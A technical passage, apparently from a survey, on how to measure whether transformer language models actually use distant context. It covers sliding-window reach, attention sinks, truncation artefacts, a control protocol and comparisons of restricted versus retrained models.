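A token more than L(w − 1) positions back cannot affect the prediction, but a token within that limit does not necessarily affect it. Chi and colleagues measured the difference between this limit and the models' actual reach, using 12-layer models that they had trained with different attention windows on texts of 512 tokens.

Their measure uses gradients. For each token in the input, they calculated how strongly the prediction would respond to a tiny change in that token's vector, and divided by the total over all tokens. Starting from the most recent token and adding backwards, they took the *empirical receptive field* to be the number of tokens needed to cover 99% of the total. They also computed the perplexity of the same target tokens with different amounts of text in front, here on scientific papers:

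| Window w | Theoretical reach (12w) | Measured reach | Perplexity, 512-token input | Perplexity, 2,048-token input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1,200 | under 512 | 7.04 | 7.03 |
| 120 | 1,440 | 768 | 6.77 | 8.90 |
| 160 | 1,920 | 1,024 | 6.41 | 67.5 |
| 320 | 3,840 | 1,536 | 6.04 | 202 |

In every row the measured reach is at most slightly more than half the theoretical one. In the last three rows it is still well beyond w, and the perplexities independently confirm this. With a window of 320, the last position attends to the same 320 positions whether the input has 512 tokens or 2,048, so the two perplexities would be equal if the window limited the context to 320 tokens. But the extra text made the predictions much worse, so its influence must have arrived through the layers. It did harm because it produced vectors that never arose in training, where the texts were too short.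 When Chi and colleagues retrained the model with w = 160 on 1,024-token texts, its perplexity stayed at 6.2 for inputs of up to 8,192 tokens.

The 99% threshold is a convention. A gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes, not the amount of information, so a distant name might account for very little of the total gradient and still determine one prediction.

Models that never trained with a window can be much worse at relaying information. In *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) masked already trained models so that each token could attend only to the first four tokens of the text and the most recent ones. With 64 tokens visible in each layer, the models kept about 99% of their average score on six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. But Llama 3.1 8B fell from 50.8% to 2.7% on a set of school mathematics problems, although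 its 32 layers gave it a theoretical reach of nearly 1,900 tokens. With 512 visible tokens, it scored 49.2%.

The same model had to find one planted fact in a longer text. With 128 visible tokens, its accuracy on one version of this task was 100% in texts of about 500 tokens, 23% at 2,000 and 9% at 4,000. The whole 2,000-token text was within the model's theoretical reach of 3,936 tokens, so information from the fact could reach the prediction wherever the fact appeared, but the model usually failed to use it.

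Guangxuan Xiao offered a mathematical explanation for this sort of failure in *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* (MIT Han Lab, 2025), concluding that the effective reach of stacked windows is proportional to w and does not grow with the number of layers. Ericsson (2025) goes through the argument in *what i've been reading*, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write it out in formulas in *LT2*.

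Xiao's estimate assumes that each position spreads its attention evenly over a window of w tokens, giving each a weight of 1/w. Influence then moves like a random walk, covering anything from 0 to w − 1 positions in each layer with equal probability. After L layers, the total distance roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.29w√L. Xiao takes twice that, 0.58w√L, as the effective range. For 32 layers and a window of 100 tokens, the effective range is about 330 tokens, compared with a theoretical reach of 3,168.

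But 0.58w√L is the width of the curve. Deng and colleagues' formula puts its centre at L(w − 1)/2, or 1,584 tokens back in this example. Taken literally, the formula implies that the most recent tokens would hardly count. For Chi and colleagues' model with w = 100, the centre would be 594 tokens back, yet more than 99% of the measured gradient fell within the last 512 tokens.

The more realistic version includes residual connections, meaning that each layer adds its result to the vector already at the position instead of replacing it. Xiao models this as a weighted average:

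new vector = α × old vector + (1 − α) × attention output

with α typically between 0.9 and 0.99. Each hop then keeps only a fraction 1 − α of the influence. Crossing a distance d takes at least d/w hops, so the influence should fall roughly as (1 − α)^(d/w). With α = 0.95 it drops to 1% at about 1.5w, and with α = 0.9 at 2w. The number of layers doesn't appear in either result.

That conclusion is too strong even on its own assumptions, because it leaves out the number of possible routes. A two-hop route can use any two of the 32 layers, which gives 496 choices, and a deeper network has more. On average, influence makes L(1 − α) hops. With α = 0.95 that is 1.6 hops in 32 layers and 3.2 in 64, so the reach grows with depth. For the 32-layer model with a window of 100, the weighted average implies that about 16% of the influence on the last position comes from more than 150 tokens back. The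 typical distance is only about 80 tokens, a small fraction of 3,168, so Xiao's broader point still holds. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites the analysis for a more moderate claim, that effective reach grows more slowly than depth and favours recent tokens.

Measured reach also exceeds the predicted 1.5 to 2 windows. In Chi and colleagues' models it was 6.4 windows for w = 120 and w = 160, and 4.8 for w = 320, though their threshold differs slightly from Xiao's. The assumption that attention is spread evenly probably matters most here. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on one token, so a hop through that head dilutes the information very little. The analysis may describe the average token fairly well but be wrong about a secret code or a name that the model has learned to pass along.

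It is safest to test directly whether a token outside the window still influences the prediction, by changing a token that lies outside the window but within L(w − 1) positions, where L is the number of layers and w is the window size, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### Which procedure tests which claim

Truncation is the only one of the three procedures that removes distant tokens completely, so it is the natural choice for testing whether a model uses them. It can also support a claim about the text itself if both mismatch terms are small, but it can't distinguish direct attention to distant tokens from information relayed through intermediate ones. The table applies only if the restriction itself doesn't impair the model's predictions.

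| Procedure | Tokens that can still affect the prediction | What a rise in loss supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncate to n tokens and recompute | The last n only | The model uses more distant tokens, by some route |
| Mask beyond w tokens in every layer | Those up to L(w − 1) positions back | Attention links longer than w − 1 matter somewhere in the text |
| Keep a cache of W entries from the start | Those up to LW positions back | The same as a mask with w = W + 1 |
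| Read everything with full attention, then drop old entries | Any earlier token, through the entries that remain | Later predictions need direct access to the old entries |

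## Errors that the restriction itself introduces

Restricting the attention window can raise a transformer's prediction error even when the hidden text contains nothing useful. In the most extreme case, hiding the first few tokens of a book raised perplexity almost a thousandfold. Restriction can also lower the error, because distant text sometimes interferes with the model's predictions. An experimenter has to separate these effects from the effect of losing information before drawing any conclusion about distant context.

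### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, had Llama-2-13B predict a book of 65,000 tokens while caching the keys and values of only the last 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5158.07. When the cache instead kept the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

Those four tokens might have contained something important, such as the book's title. To check, the researchers replaced them with four line breaks and measured a perplexity of 5.60. Leaving out the initial tokens had raised the loss by 6.86 nats per token, and the line breaks removed all but 0.04 of that increase. The increase therefore came from having no initial tokens in the cache, regardless of what those tokens were.

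Above the two lowest layers of Llama-2-7B, heads attend heavily to the first token regardless of its content. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. The first token's exponentiated score makes up much of the softmax denominator, so a window that excludes it greatly increases the weights on the remaining tokens.

The size of the damage varies between models. On 400,000 tokens of books, with the same total cache size in both conditions, the perplexities were:

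| Model | Recent tokens only | Four initial tokens kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3359.95 | 9.59 |

Falcon's result is the most likely to mislead. A perplexity in the thousands is obviously a malfunction, but a 48% rise looks like a plausible effect of the shorter window, so someone who had tested only Falcon might have concluded that it relied on distant text.

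Keeping one initial token was enough to repair Falcon, while Llama-2-7B's perplexity fell from 11.88 with one token to 10.51 with two, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues kept four initial tokens visible in their masking experiments for this reason, so missing attention sinks can't explain the failures they found at retrieving planted facts.

Truncation with recomputation avoids the problem because the shortened text has a new first token. Like any first token, it has vectors computed without earlier context, so it can serve as a new sink. The token at the left edge of a sliding window usually can't, because the model computed its vectors when it was an ordinary token in the middle of the text. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on 20,000-token texts, recomputation gave nearly the same perplexity as a cache with the four initial tokens.

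### Why sinks form

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must attend to some token even when none is relevant. It can still contribute almost nothing to the output by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is very short. The first token is convenient for this because every later position can attend to it.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B were much shorter than those of other tokens, while its keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which gave it high scores. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the head's attention on average. This was true of 99% of the model's heads on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens.

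They also trained small models from scratch to see what sinks depend on. Sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, with every position encoding they tried and also without any. When they gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero, the sink moved from the first token to that key. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight that doesn't depend on the others, nearly eliminated sinks. In a model with a billion parameters, this change reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss from 3.07 to 3.10.

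A sink also limits how strongly tokens influence one another. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers of Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the marker that opens the text. Removing the sink therefore changes how the model processes the recent tokens, which the experimenter meant to leave alone.

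Even a sink with short value vectors may contribute to the head's output. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a head receives nearly the same vector from its sinks at every position. This vector acts as a constant added to the head's output, and later layers were trained with that constant present.

### Models with built-in sinks, or none

Some recent models have a sink that isn't a token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number in the softmax denominator of each head, which lets the head attend to nothing. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adopts the same design. If aᵢⱼ is the score between positions i and j, and b is the head's learned number, the attention weight is:

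αᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ))

With token scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a sink score of b = 3, the attention weights on the tokens are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.64 goes to no token. A window mask doesn't remove this sink, and *Heads of Security* (2026) confirms this for gpt-oss.

Xiaomi's own comparison shows how easily a missing sink can be mistaken for missing context. The company trained four versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. One had full attention throughout, two limited most layers to 128 tokens, with and without the learned sink, and one had a 512-token window with the sink. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the full-attention model scored 57.3, the 128-token model with the sink scored 58.3, and the 128-token model without it scored 54.9. Without the result for the 128-token model with the sink, the lowest score would suggest that the window had removed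 something useful. On a test of school mathematics, both 128-token models scored 36.9, so the size of the error also depends on the task.

Gating is another way to avoid sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each head's output by a factor that depends on the current token and can be close to zero, so a head can contribute almost nothing without a sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that gating cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model, but they didn't find the same effect in their own models of about a million parameters. Kimi K3, a 2026 model with a million-token context, combines gated attention with layers that keep a fixed-size state. Its developers reported benchmark scores but no sink measurements.

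A built-in sink doesn't guarantee that the initial tokens are safe to drop. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with a fixed 1 added to the softmax denominator, which also lets the model attend to nothing. Its perplexity was 29,214 when its cache held only recent tokens, compared with 27.87 for an ordinary model of the same size. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss may still rely on its start token, because its learned sink has no value vector and can't supply a constant. The simplest precaution is to keep the initial tokens in every model and check whether removing them matters.

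### Redistributed attention weights

Sinks are an extreme case of an error that can arise whenever a mask hides something. Suppose the hidden positions had a total attention weight of s. Let h be the weighted average of their value vectors and k the weighted average of the others. Then:

original output = s·h + (1 − s)·k

output after masking = k

change = s·(k − h)

Each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If a sink has 80% of the weight and a value vector near zero, removing it makes the head's output about five times as large. Barbero and colleagues report that almost 80% of Llama 405B's attention is on the first token in a typical prompt. The change can be large even if h is the same in every text and therefore contains no information about the current one.

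Fu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models*, give an example with five scores: 1.5, 5.0, 2.4, 0.5 and 1.3. The softmax assigns a weight of 0.88 to the second token and 0.07 to the third. If a mask hides the second token, the weight on the third rises to 0.53, although its score hasn't changed.

A built-in sink reduces this effect because it absorbs part of the freed weight. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, hiding the first token triples the other two weights in an ordinary head. With a learned sink of b = 3, they grow by only 31%.

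An experimenter can avoid the redistribution by computing the attention weights as usual, leaving them unchanged, and replacing only the value vectors of the hidden tokens, either with zeros or with an average taken over many texts. The average is usually better because it preserves any constant contribution that later layers depend on. This method doesn't completely remove the distant text, because the weights still depend on the hidden tokens' keys and can carry some information about them.

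### Changed position numbers

When an experimenter truncates a text, token 5,000 may become token 500. In a model that adds a separate vector for each position number, this changes the input for the tokens that remain. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Truncation doesn't change those distances. But if the experimenter keeps a few initial tokens along with the recent ones, they have to decide how far apart to place the two groups.

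Xiao and colleagues renumbered the tokens to remove the gap in positions. If the cache held tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model was processing token 9, they numbered these eight tokens from 0 to 7. This was essential because their texts ran to millions of tokens, far beyond any distance that occurred in training. For a text within the training length, keeping the original numbers is usually better, because long distances also occurred in training and the restriction then changes only which tokens the model can attend to.

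Positions the model did not see in training can also raise the loss of the full-context run. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained a model on 512-token inputs with the sine and cosine encoding of the original transformer. Its perplexity was 18.35 with 512 tokens of input and 204.42 with 1,024. If the longer input were taken as the full context, restricting the model to 512 tokens would lower the loss by 2.4 nats. Perplexity changed much less with other encodings. It went from 17.92 to 18.51 with a learned adjustment for distance, and from 17.98 to 17.92 with ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance.

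Reusing cached vectors under new position numbers causes a further problem in models that add position vectors to the input. The model computed each cached vector from an input that included the old position, so the vector still encodes that position. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) solved this in *Shortformer* by adding position vectors to queries and keys but not to values, so the cached vectors contained no explicit position.

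Keeping the tokens' original position numbers can remove an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink partly to how the model's first layer transforms the encoding of the first position. If an experimenter feeds GPT-2 only the last 500 tokens of a longer text under their original numbers, no token occupies the first position and the sink may not form. Keeping the text's first token at its original position avoids this.

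### Inputs that begin mid-sentence

A cut at a fixed number of tokens usually falls inside a sentence, and sometimes inside a word. If a text contains "She denied that the bridge was safe" and the cut falls before "the bridge", the remaining words state the opposite of what she said. The model may then predict badly because it lacks words just beyond the boundary, so the error is weak evidence about whether text a thousand tokens further back matters.

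Text that starts mid-sentence is not in itself unusual input for most models, because developers commonly join their training documents end to end and cut the result into equal pieces. A piece can therefore start with any token, as Gu and colleagues explain. Llama 2's developers added a start marker before this cutting, so the first position usually held an arbitrary token, as Xiao and colleagues note. If a model always had a start marker in the first position during training, the experimenter should put the marker in front of the shortened text too.

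The experimenter can measure the error from starting the context mid-sentence by moving the cut back to the start of that sentence and comparing the loss on the same targets. With a context of 1,000 tokens, the few extra tokens will probably make little difference, but with a context of 20, they may include the subject of the sentence being predicted. If the loss changes noticeably, the cut should fall at a sentence boundary in every run.

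### Poor predictions at the start of each segment

Scoring a long text in separate blocks causes a much larger error, because the first tokens of each block have little context. In a block of 128 tokens, only half have 64 or more tokens before them. Press and colleagues named this the "early token curse" in 2020. Splitting the text into longer blocks leaves fewer tokens with little context, which lowers the average loss even if the model makes no use of the most distant tokens.

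They measured the effect with a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text, training a separate copy for each input length. Each copy scored the same text twice, once in separate blocks and once with a window that moved forward one token at a time, so that nearly every prediction had the maximum context.

| Input length | Perplexity, separate blocks | Perplexity, moving window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 35.37 | 24.98 |
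| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

Increasing the context length from 32 to 3,072 tokens lowers the loss by 0.64 nats with separate blocks and by 0.33 with the moving window, so block starts account for about half the apparent benefit of context in the separate-block test. Going from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens improves perplexity by 2.4% with separate blocks but by only 0.3% with the moving window. An experimenter using separate blocks would have attributed the 2.4% improvement to the more distant tokens, when almost all of it came from having fewer block starts.

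The same error affected the first results for ALiBi. A model trained on 512-token inputs appeared to benefit from longer ones, because its perplexity fell from 19.73 to 18.40 as the blocks grew to 3,072 tokens. But when the window moved one token at a time, perplexity rose slightly, from 17.98 to 18.3. Press and colleagues (2021) therefore suggested that the model might not be using contexts longer than those in its training.

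For the 3,072-token model, moving the window one token at a time was almost 300 times slower than scoring in blocks. Moving it 512 tokens at a time and scoring only the new tokens gave the same perplexity as the one-token step. Each scored token had at least 2,560 tokens before it.

### When cutting distant text helps

The window effect can also be too small, or negative, when the removed text was interfering with the prediction. Xiao and colleagues found that MPT-7B predicted books slightly worse with more context. Its perplexity rose from 14.12 with a cache of 256 entries to 14.99 with 2,048, although both caches included four initial tokens. In the equation for the window effect, this interference is part of K_full, the mismatch under the full context.

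Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, separated the effects of interference and lost information by choosing what to delete. One of the benchmarks, BABILong, contains questions about short statements on people and objects, which are hidden among passages from books. Arjmandi shortened each prompt to a quarter of its length in two ways. The naive method removed the middle of the prompt. The selective method kept all the relevant statements and removed only text around them.

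For one task with 32,000-token prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 had an accuracy of 0.95 in one full-length run and 1.00 in another. Naive truncation reduced it to 0.30, while selective truncation left it at 0.95. There were only 20 prompts, so these figures mean 19 or 20 correct answers, then 6, then 19. The averages over all 240 BABILong prompts are more reliable:

| Model | Full length | Quarter, naive | Quarter, selective |
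| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

The naive method kept all the relevant statements in fewer than 1% of prompts, so most of the drop in performance came from asking questions whose answers were partly or wholly missing. The two smaller models did better with the selectively shortened prompt than with the full one, because the irrelevant passages had made the task harder for them. Testing only the naive cut would have hidden this improvement, since the loss from missing statements was much larger.

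Arjmandi's naive method removed the middle of the prompt, not its most distant part, and the experiment measured accuracy instead of loss, so it doesn't show how much distraction reduces the window effect in ordinary text. It can also be hard to tell which text is irrelevant. On a benchmark built from long conversations, Sonnet's score fell by 0.11 even when Arjmandi deleted only exchanges that weren't needed for the answer, perhaps because those exchanges supplied some of the context.

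Even text that contains the right answer can make prediction worse. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a word up to 30 times and then started a new sentence that the same word could complete. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability of the word was 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after thirty. All 13 models tested showed a decline, though its size varied widely. Deleting some of the copies would therefore lower the loss on the word, even though the deleted text matches it exactly.

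### A protocol

These errors call for a few controls that an experimenter can apply to an already trained model. (Retraining the model with the restriction removes some of them by another route.)

1. **Use the same target tokens.** Choose targets far enough into each document to have the complete context in every condition, and keep that context within the model's training length. Subtract the losses token by token before averaging.

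2. **Keep the sinks.** Leave the start marker and the first four tokens visible in every run. Repeat a few runs with eight to see whether four were enough, and with line breaks in place of the original tokens to check that their content isn't helping.

3. **Preserve positions.** Leave each remaining token at its original number, with a gap where the deleted text was. If the software can only number tokens consecutively, compare the result with a mask that leaves the whole input in place.

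4. **Add a random mask of equal size.** Hide the same number of positions in the same layers and heads, but choose them at random, leaving the sinks alone. Repeat this with several random choices. If it raises the loss as much as hiding the distant tokens does, the rise is no evidence that distance matters.

5. **Replace the distant text as well as deleting it.** Put in text of the same length from another document, so that neither the length nor the position numbers change.

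The random mask is most informative when it hides a small part of the text. With 5,000 tokens of context, an experimenter can compare hiding the 500 most distant tokens with hiding 500 chosen at random. But a window of 1,000 tokens hides 4,000, and a random mask that hides as many would cover about four-fifths of the recent tokens. The loss would then rise mainly because the model could no longer attend to most of the words just before the target. Two masks that hide the same number of tokens can also remove very different amounts of attention weight, so recording the amount each one removes is useful.

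Unlike deletion, replacement can mislead the model by adding unrelated text. Wang's experiment shows how to check for this by comparing several substitutes. Deleting the repeated words, replacing them with random filler of the same length, and replacing them with thirty copies of an unrelated word each reduced the target's probability to below 0.001 in the four models tested. Because the probability fell with or without filler, the original probability must have come from the repeated word itself, not from the length of the text before it.

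If deleting the distant text and replacing it with other text both raise the loss, that is good evidence that the original text was helping. If only deletion raises the loss, the shortened input is probably disturbing the model, since replacing the content made no difference. If only replacement raises it, the new text may be misleading, and the experimenter should try text from other documents before concluding that the model needed the original.

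## Restricting a trained model or training a restricted one

The protocol above applies the restriction to a model that was trained without it. An experimenter can also train a new model with only the restricted context and compare its loss with that of a model trained on the full context. The two experiments can give very different results for the same text and window.

### Why the results differ

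Restricting a trained model measures how much that model relies on distant tokens, but the result also includes the effect of giving it unfamiliar input. Training a new model under the restriction measures how much distant tokens improve prediction for models of that class. The new model is familiar with the restricted context, but it may also have learned to compensate for the missing tokens, such as by making better use of nearby words or relaying information through the layers.

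Let θ_full be a model trained with the full context and θ_short one trained with the short context. L_short and L_full are the losses with each context:

rise in the finished model = L_short(θ_full) − L_full(θ_full)

rise with retraining = L_short(θ_short) − L_full(θ_full)

The difference between the two losses, L_short(θ_full) − L_short(θ_short), is the part of the rise in loss that retraining removes. With perfect training, this difference could not be negative, because training with the short window could also have arrived at θ_full.

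Fu and colleagues ran both experiments on web text, with inputs of 1,024 tokens. Their full-attention model had a loss of 2.97 nats. Limiting its attention window to 128 tokens raised the loss to 3.30, while a model trained with that window from the start reached 3.13. Training with the window therefore avoided about half of the increase. This was probably partly because the full-attention model wasn't used to the restricted input, including the missing attention sinks, and partly because the windowed model had learned substitutes for distant context. The three losses alone aren't enough to separate these two effects.

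On books, a kind of text that these models had not trained on, the full-attention model had a loss of 5.34, and limiting its window *lowered* the loss to 5.07. The model trained with the window did better still, at 4.82. (The book results deserve less weight, because two of the published values are identical to those for web text, which looks like a copying error.)

If a restricted model gets too little training, distant context can look more important than it is. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared their masked models with versions that other researchers had retrained after replacing full attention with mechanisms that need less computation. One such method, LoLCATs, combines a window with a fixed-size memory and needs only 40 million tokens of retraining. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.9% on the MMLU knowledge test with LoLCATs, while the original model scored 65.4% with full attention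 and 60.6% when masked without any retraining.

### Usable information

O'Connor and Andreas trained new models because they wanted to separate lost information from unfamiliar input. They used a measure called usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues had defined in 2020. It starts from a class V of models, for example every possible setting of the weights in one transformer design. The usable information that a context C provides about the next token X is:

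I_V(C → X) = min E[−log p(X)] − min E[−log p(X | C)]

E is the average over the text. The first minimum is the lowest average loss that any model in V can reach without the context, and the second is the lowest with it. Different models can reach the two minima. If V contained every possible predictor, the difference between the minima would be ordinary mutual information. For the hashed password, this difference is zero in any class of efficient predictors.

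To find what distant tokens add, subtract the usable information in the recent tokens from that in the full context. The losses without any context cancel, which leaves:

usable information added by distant tokens = min L_short − min L_full

When a separate model is trained for each context, the window effect in the earlier equation equals I(X; D | R) + K_short − K_full, with both mismatch terms at the lowest values the model class allows. Retraining can remove the avoidable part of K_short but not the part caused by the limits of the model class, so the result still depends on both the text and the models.

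O'Connor and Andreas also wanted to know which features of the distant text provide the information. They altered the distant tokens in some way, for example by shuffling them, trained a new model on the altered text, and calculated the *ablated information*:

ablated information = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_short − L_full)

A value of 0 means the alteration removed nothing useful, and a value of 1 means keeping the altered tokens was no better than having no distant tokens.

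In O'Connor and Andreas's experiments, extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%, which corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.04 nats. Suppose the loss was 3.0000 with the full context (an invented figure), 3.0400 without the distant tokens, and 3.0336 with the distant words shuffled. The ablated information is then 0.0336/0.0400 = 0.84, the value they found for shuffling all the words at long range.

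Ten percentage points of ablated information correspond to only about 0.004 nats of loss, or 0.4% in perplexity, so the percentages can make small effects look large.

### Which features of distant text helped

O'Connor and Andreas trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on WikiText-103, a 103-million-word collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input had 512 distant tokens followed by up to 512 ordinary ones, and they scored only the ordinary tokens. For each alteration to the distant tokens, they trained two models from different random starting weights and averaged their losses on held-out text. The study took roughly a hundred training runs.

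They reported results separately for the first 256 tokens after the altered text, which they called mid-range, and for the next 256, which they called long-range. Some of the alterations removed these shares of the usable information:

| Change to the distant text | Mid-range | Long-range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle three-word groups across the whole stretch | 31% | 50% |
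| Shuffle three-word groups within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Keep only nouns | 20% | below 0 |

Word order mattered even for words more than 256 tokens away, whereas shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had made no difference to the 2018 LSTM. Keeping groups of three words together preserved half of the long-range information, and reordering whole sentences removed only 14% of it, so most of the useful order was local.

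Shuffling within a three-word group can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". O'Connor and Andreas considered the resulting losses of 14% and 41% relatively small, and concluded that the models made little use of exact sentence meaning in distant text. The 41% loss, measured for long-range context, does not seem small as a share, but it amounts to less than 0.02 nats.

Distant text does more than supply names that come up again later, since keeping only names and quantities still removed about a third of the information. Keeping all content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) removed none of the information at long range, and the models trained on content words predicted slightly better than those trained on the complete text.

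### Changing the text only at evaluation

O'Connor and Andreas then repeated several of these tests using the older method of altering the text given to an already trained model. For this they trained a new full-context model, randomly replacing some of the distant tokens with padding, a meaningless filler token. The model's training therefore included the same padding that replaced deleted words in the tests.

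In both experiments, shuffling words within three-word groups, or the groups within sentences, was among the least harmful changes at mid-range. But deleting all words except certain parts of speech raised the loss considerably in models not trained with that deletion, even where it had removed no usable information for models trained with it.

The retrained models show that a transformer of this design can predict just as well without words such as "the" and "of" hundreds of tokens back, although the evaluation test alone might have suggested that predictions depend on them. The finished model may still use those words, for example to work out how the nouns around them relate, or it may predict badly after a list of content words because it was trained on complete sentences. The evaluation test can't distinguish these explanations, and neither can retraining, because it produces a different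 model.

### Longer contexts and overfitting

Deleting words can't add information, so something else must explain why predictions were better from content words alone. O'Connor and Andreas suggested overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text that don't help it predict new text. Their full-context model had a perplexity about 11% higher on held-out text than on its training text. Removing the function words may have left the model with fewer details to memorise while preserving most of the useful content.

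They tested this idea by filling the freed space with nouns and verbs from further back in the article. If the shorter text had helped by reducing overfitting, adding words should have cancelled some of the improvement. Usable information rose by 0.2% at mid-range and fell by 0.6% at long range. These changes are consistent with overfitting, but they are tiny.

A simpler explanation is that deleting function words may have made the remaining words easier to use by moving them closer to the token being predicted, since the padding went at the start of the input. Comparing losses on the training text would help decide between the two explanations, because if overfitting is the cause, the model with complete sentences should have a lower loss there.

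More recent experiments support the idea that longer contexts can increase overfitting. Kavian and colleagues trained a separate six-layer transformer for each of seven context lengths, from 2 to 128 tokens, on a collection of short stories, using the same number of training steps for each. As the context grew, the loss fell on both the training text and the held-out text over most of the range, but it fell further on the training text, so the gap between the two losses widened.

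In the hourly time series, the gap between training and test loss grew from about 0.07 with the shortest histories to about 0.17 with the longest. The benefit of a longer history was therefore about 0.10 greater on the training data than on the test data, and a window effect calculated from training losses would have overstated the value of distant context by that amount.

Kavian and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the average gap. The main version grows with context length, because in a longer context each token influences the predictions at more later positions. This doesn't prove that the gap itself has to grow.

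Using held-out text avoids the overstatement but can cause an understatement. If the full-context model overfits more than the short-context one, its loss on new text is inflated, and distant tokens appear less useful than they would with more training data.

### Models built with windows

Developers increasingly train models with windowed attention to save computation, and their comparisons are in effect large retraining experiments. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) reports a small experiment with extremely short windows. When each position could attend only to itself, the loss was 2.49. Letting it also attend to the previous token in every layer reduced the loss to 1.57. Longer windows changed the loss only modestly and did not always lower it. The models trained for just 3,000 steps, so they might have made better use of wider windows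 with longer training. Still, training can clearly achieve a lot with very short attention links.

In *Post-Boundary Bridge*, Yang (2026) compared larger models, each with 20 layers and 205 million parameters, trained on the same 4.1 billion tokens of educational web text. The retrieval test placed a word at least 128 tokens before the question and offered four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

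| Attention | Perplexity | Retrieval accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full in all 20 layers | 21.52 | 52.4% |
| 128-token window in all 20 layers | 23.31 | 25.2% |
| Window in 15 layers, full in 5 | 21.29 | 53.7% |

The windowed model's retrieval accuracy was no better than chance, even though its perplexity was only 8% higher than the full-attention model's, a difference of 0.08 nats. Average loss alone would therefore have understated the harm done by the restriction. The model's layers could in theory relay information across 2,540 tokens, enough for seven of the fifteen distances tested. It evidently did not learn to relay a single arbitrary word because doing so would have helped little in predicting ordinary web text.

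Five full-attention layers were enough to restore both scores. The mixed model's slightly better perplexity may not mean much, since a second full-attention model, trained from a different random seed, reached 21.38. Such random variation matters more when the effects are small. The two full-attention models differ by 0.0065 nats, about a sixth of the total benefit that O'Connor and Andreas were dividing among features of the text.

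Yang also truncated the input of the trained models to 128 tokens, which raised the full-attention model's loss by 0.21 nats. That is more than twice the 0.08-nat gap between it and the model trained with a 128-token window. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much of the loss retraining removes, because truncation also cuts off information that a windowed model's layers could relay from further back, and because the truncation test scored far fewer tokens.

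### Short windows and long-term memory

A model can also carry distant information without attention. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) combined windowed attention with xLSTM layers, a recurrent design that stores information from earlier text in a fixed-size memory. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens of web text and code, and measured perplexity on code, where the documents were about ten times as long as the web pages.

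| Layers | Window | Perplexity | Loss above full attention (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | none | 2.431 | 0 |
| Windowed attention only | 128 | 3.036 | 0.222 |
| Recurrent only | no attention | 2.602 | 0.068 |
| Half windowed, half recurrent | 128 | 2.551 | 0.048 |
| Half windowed, half recurrent | 2,048 | 2.523 | 0.037 |

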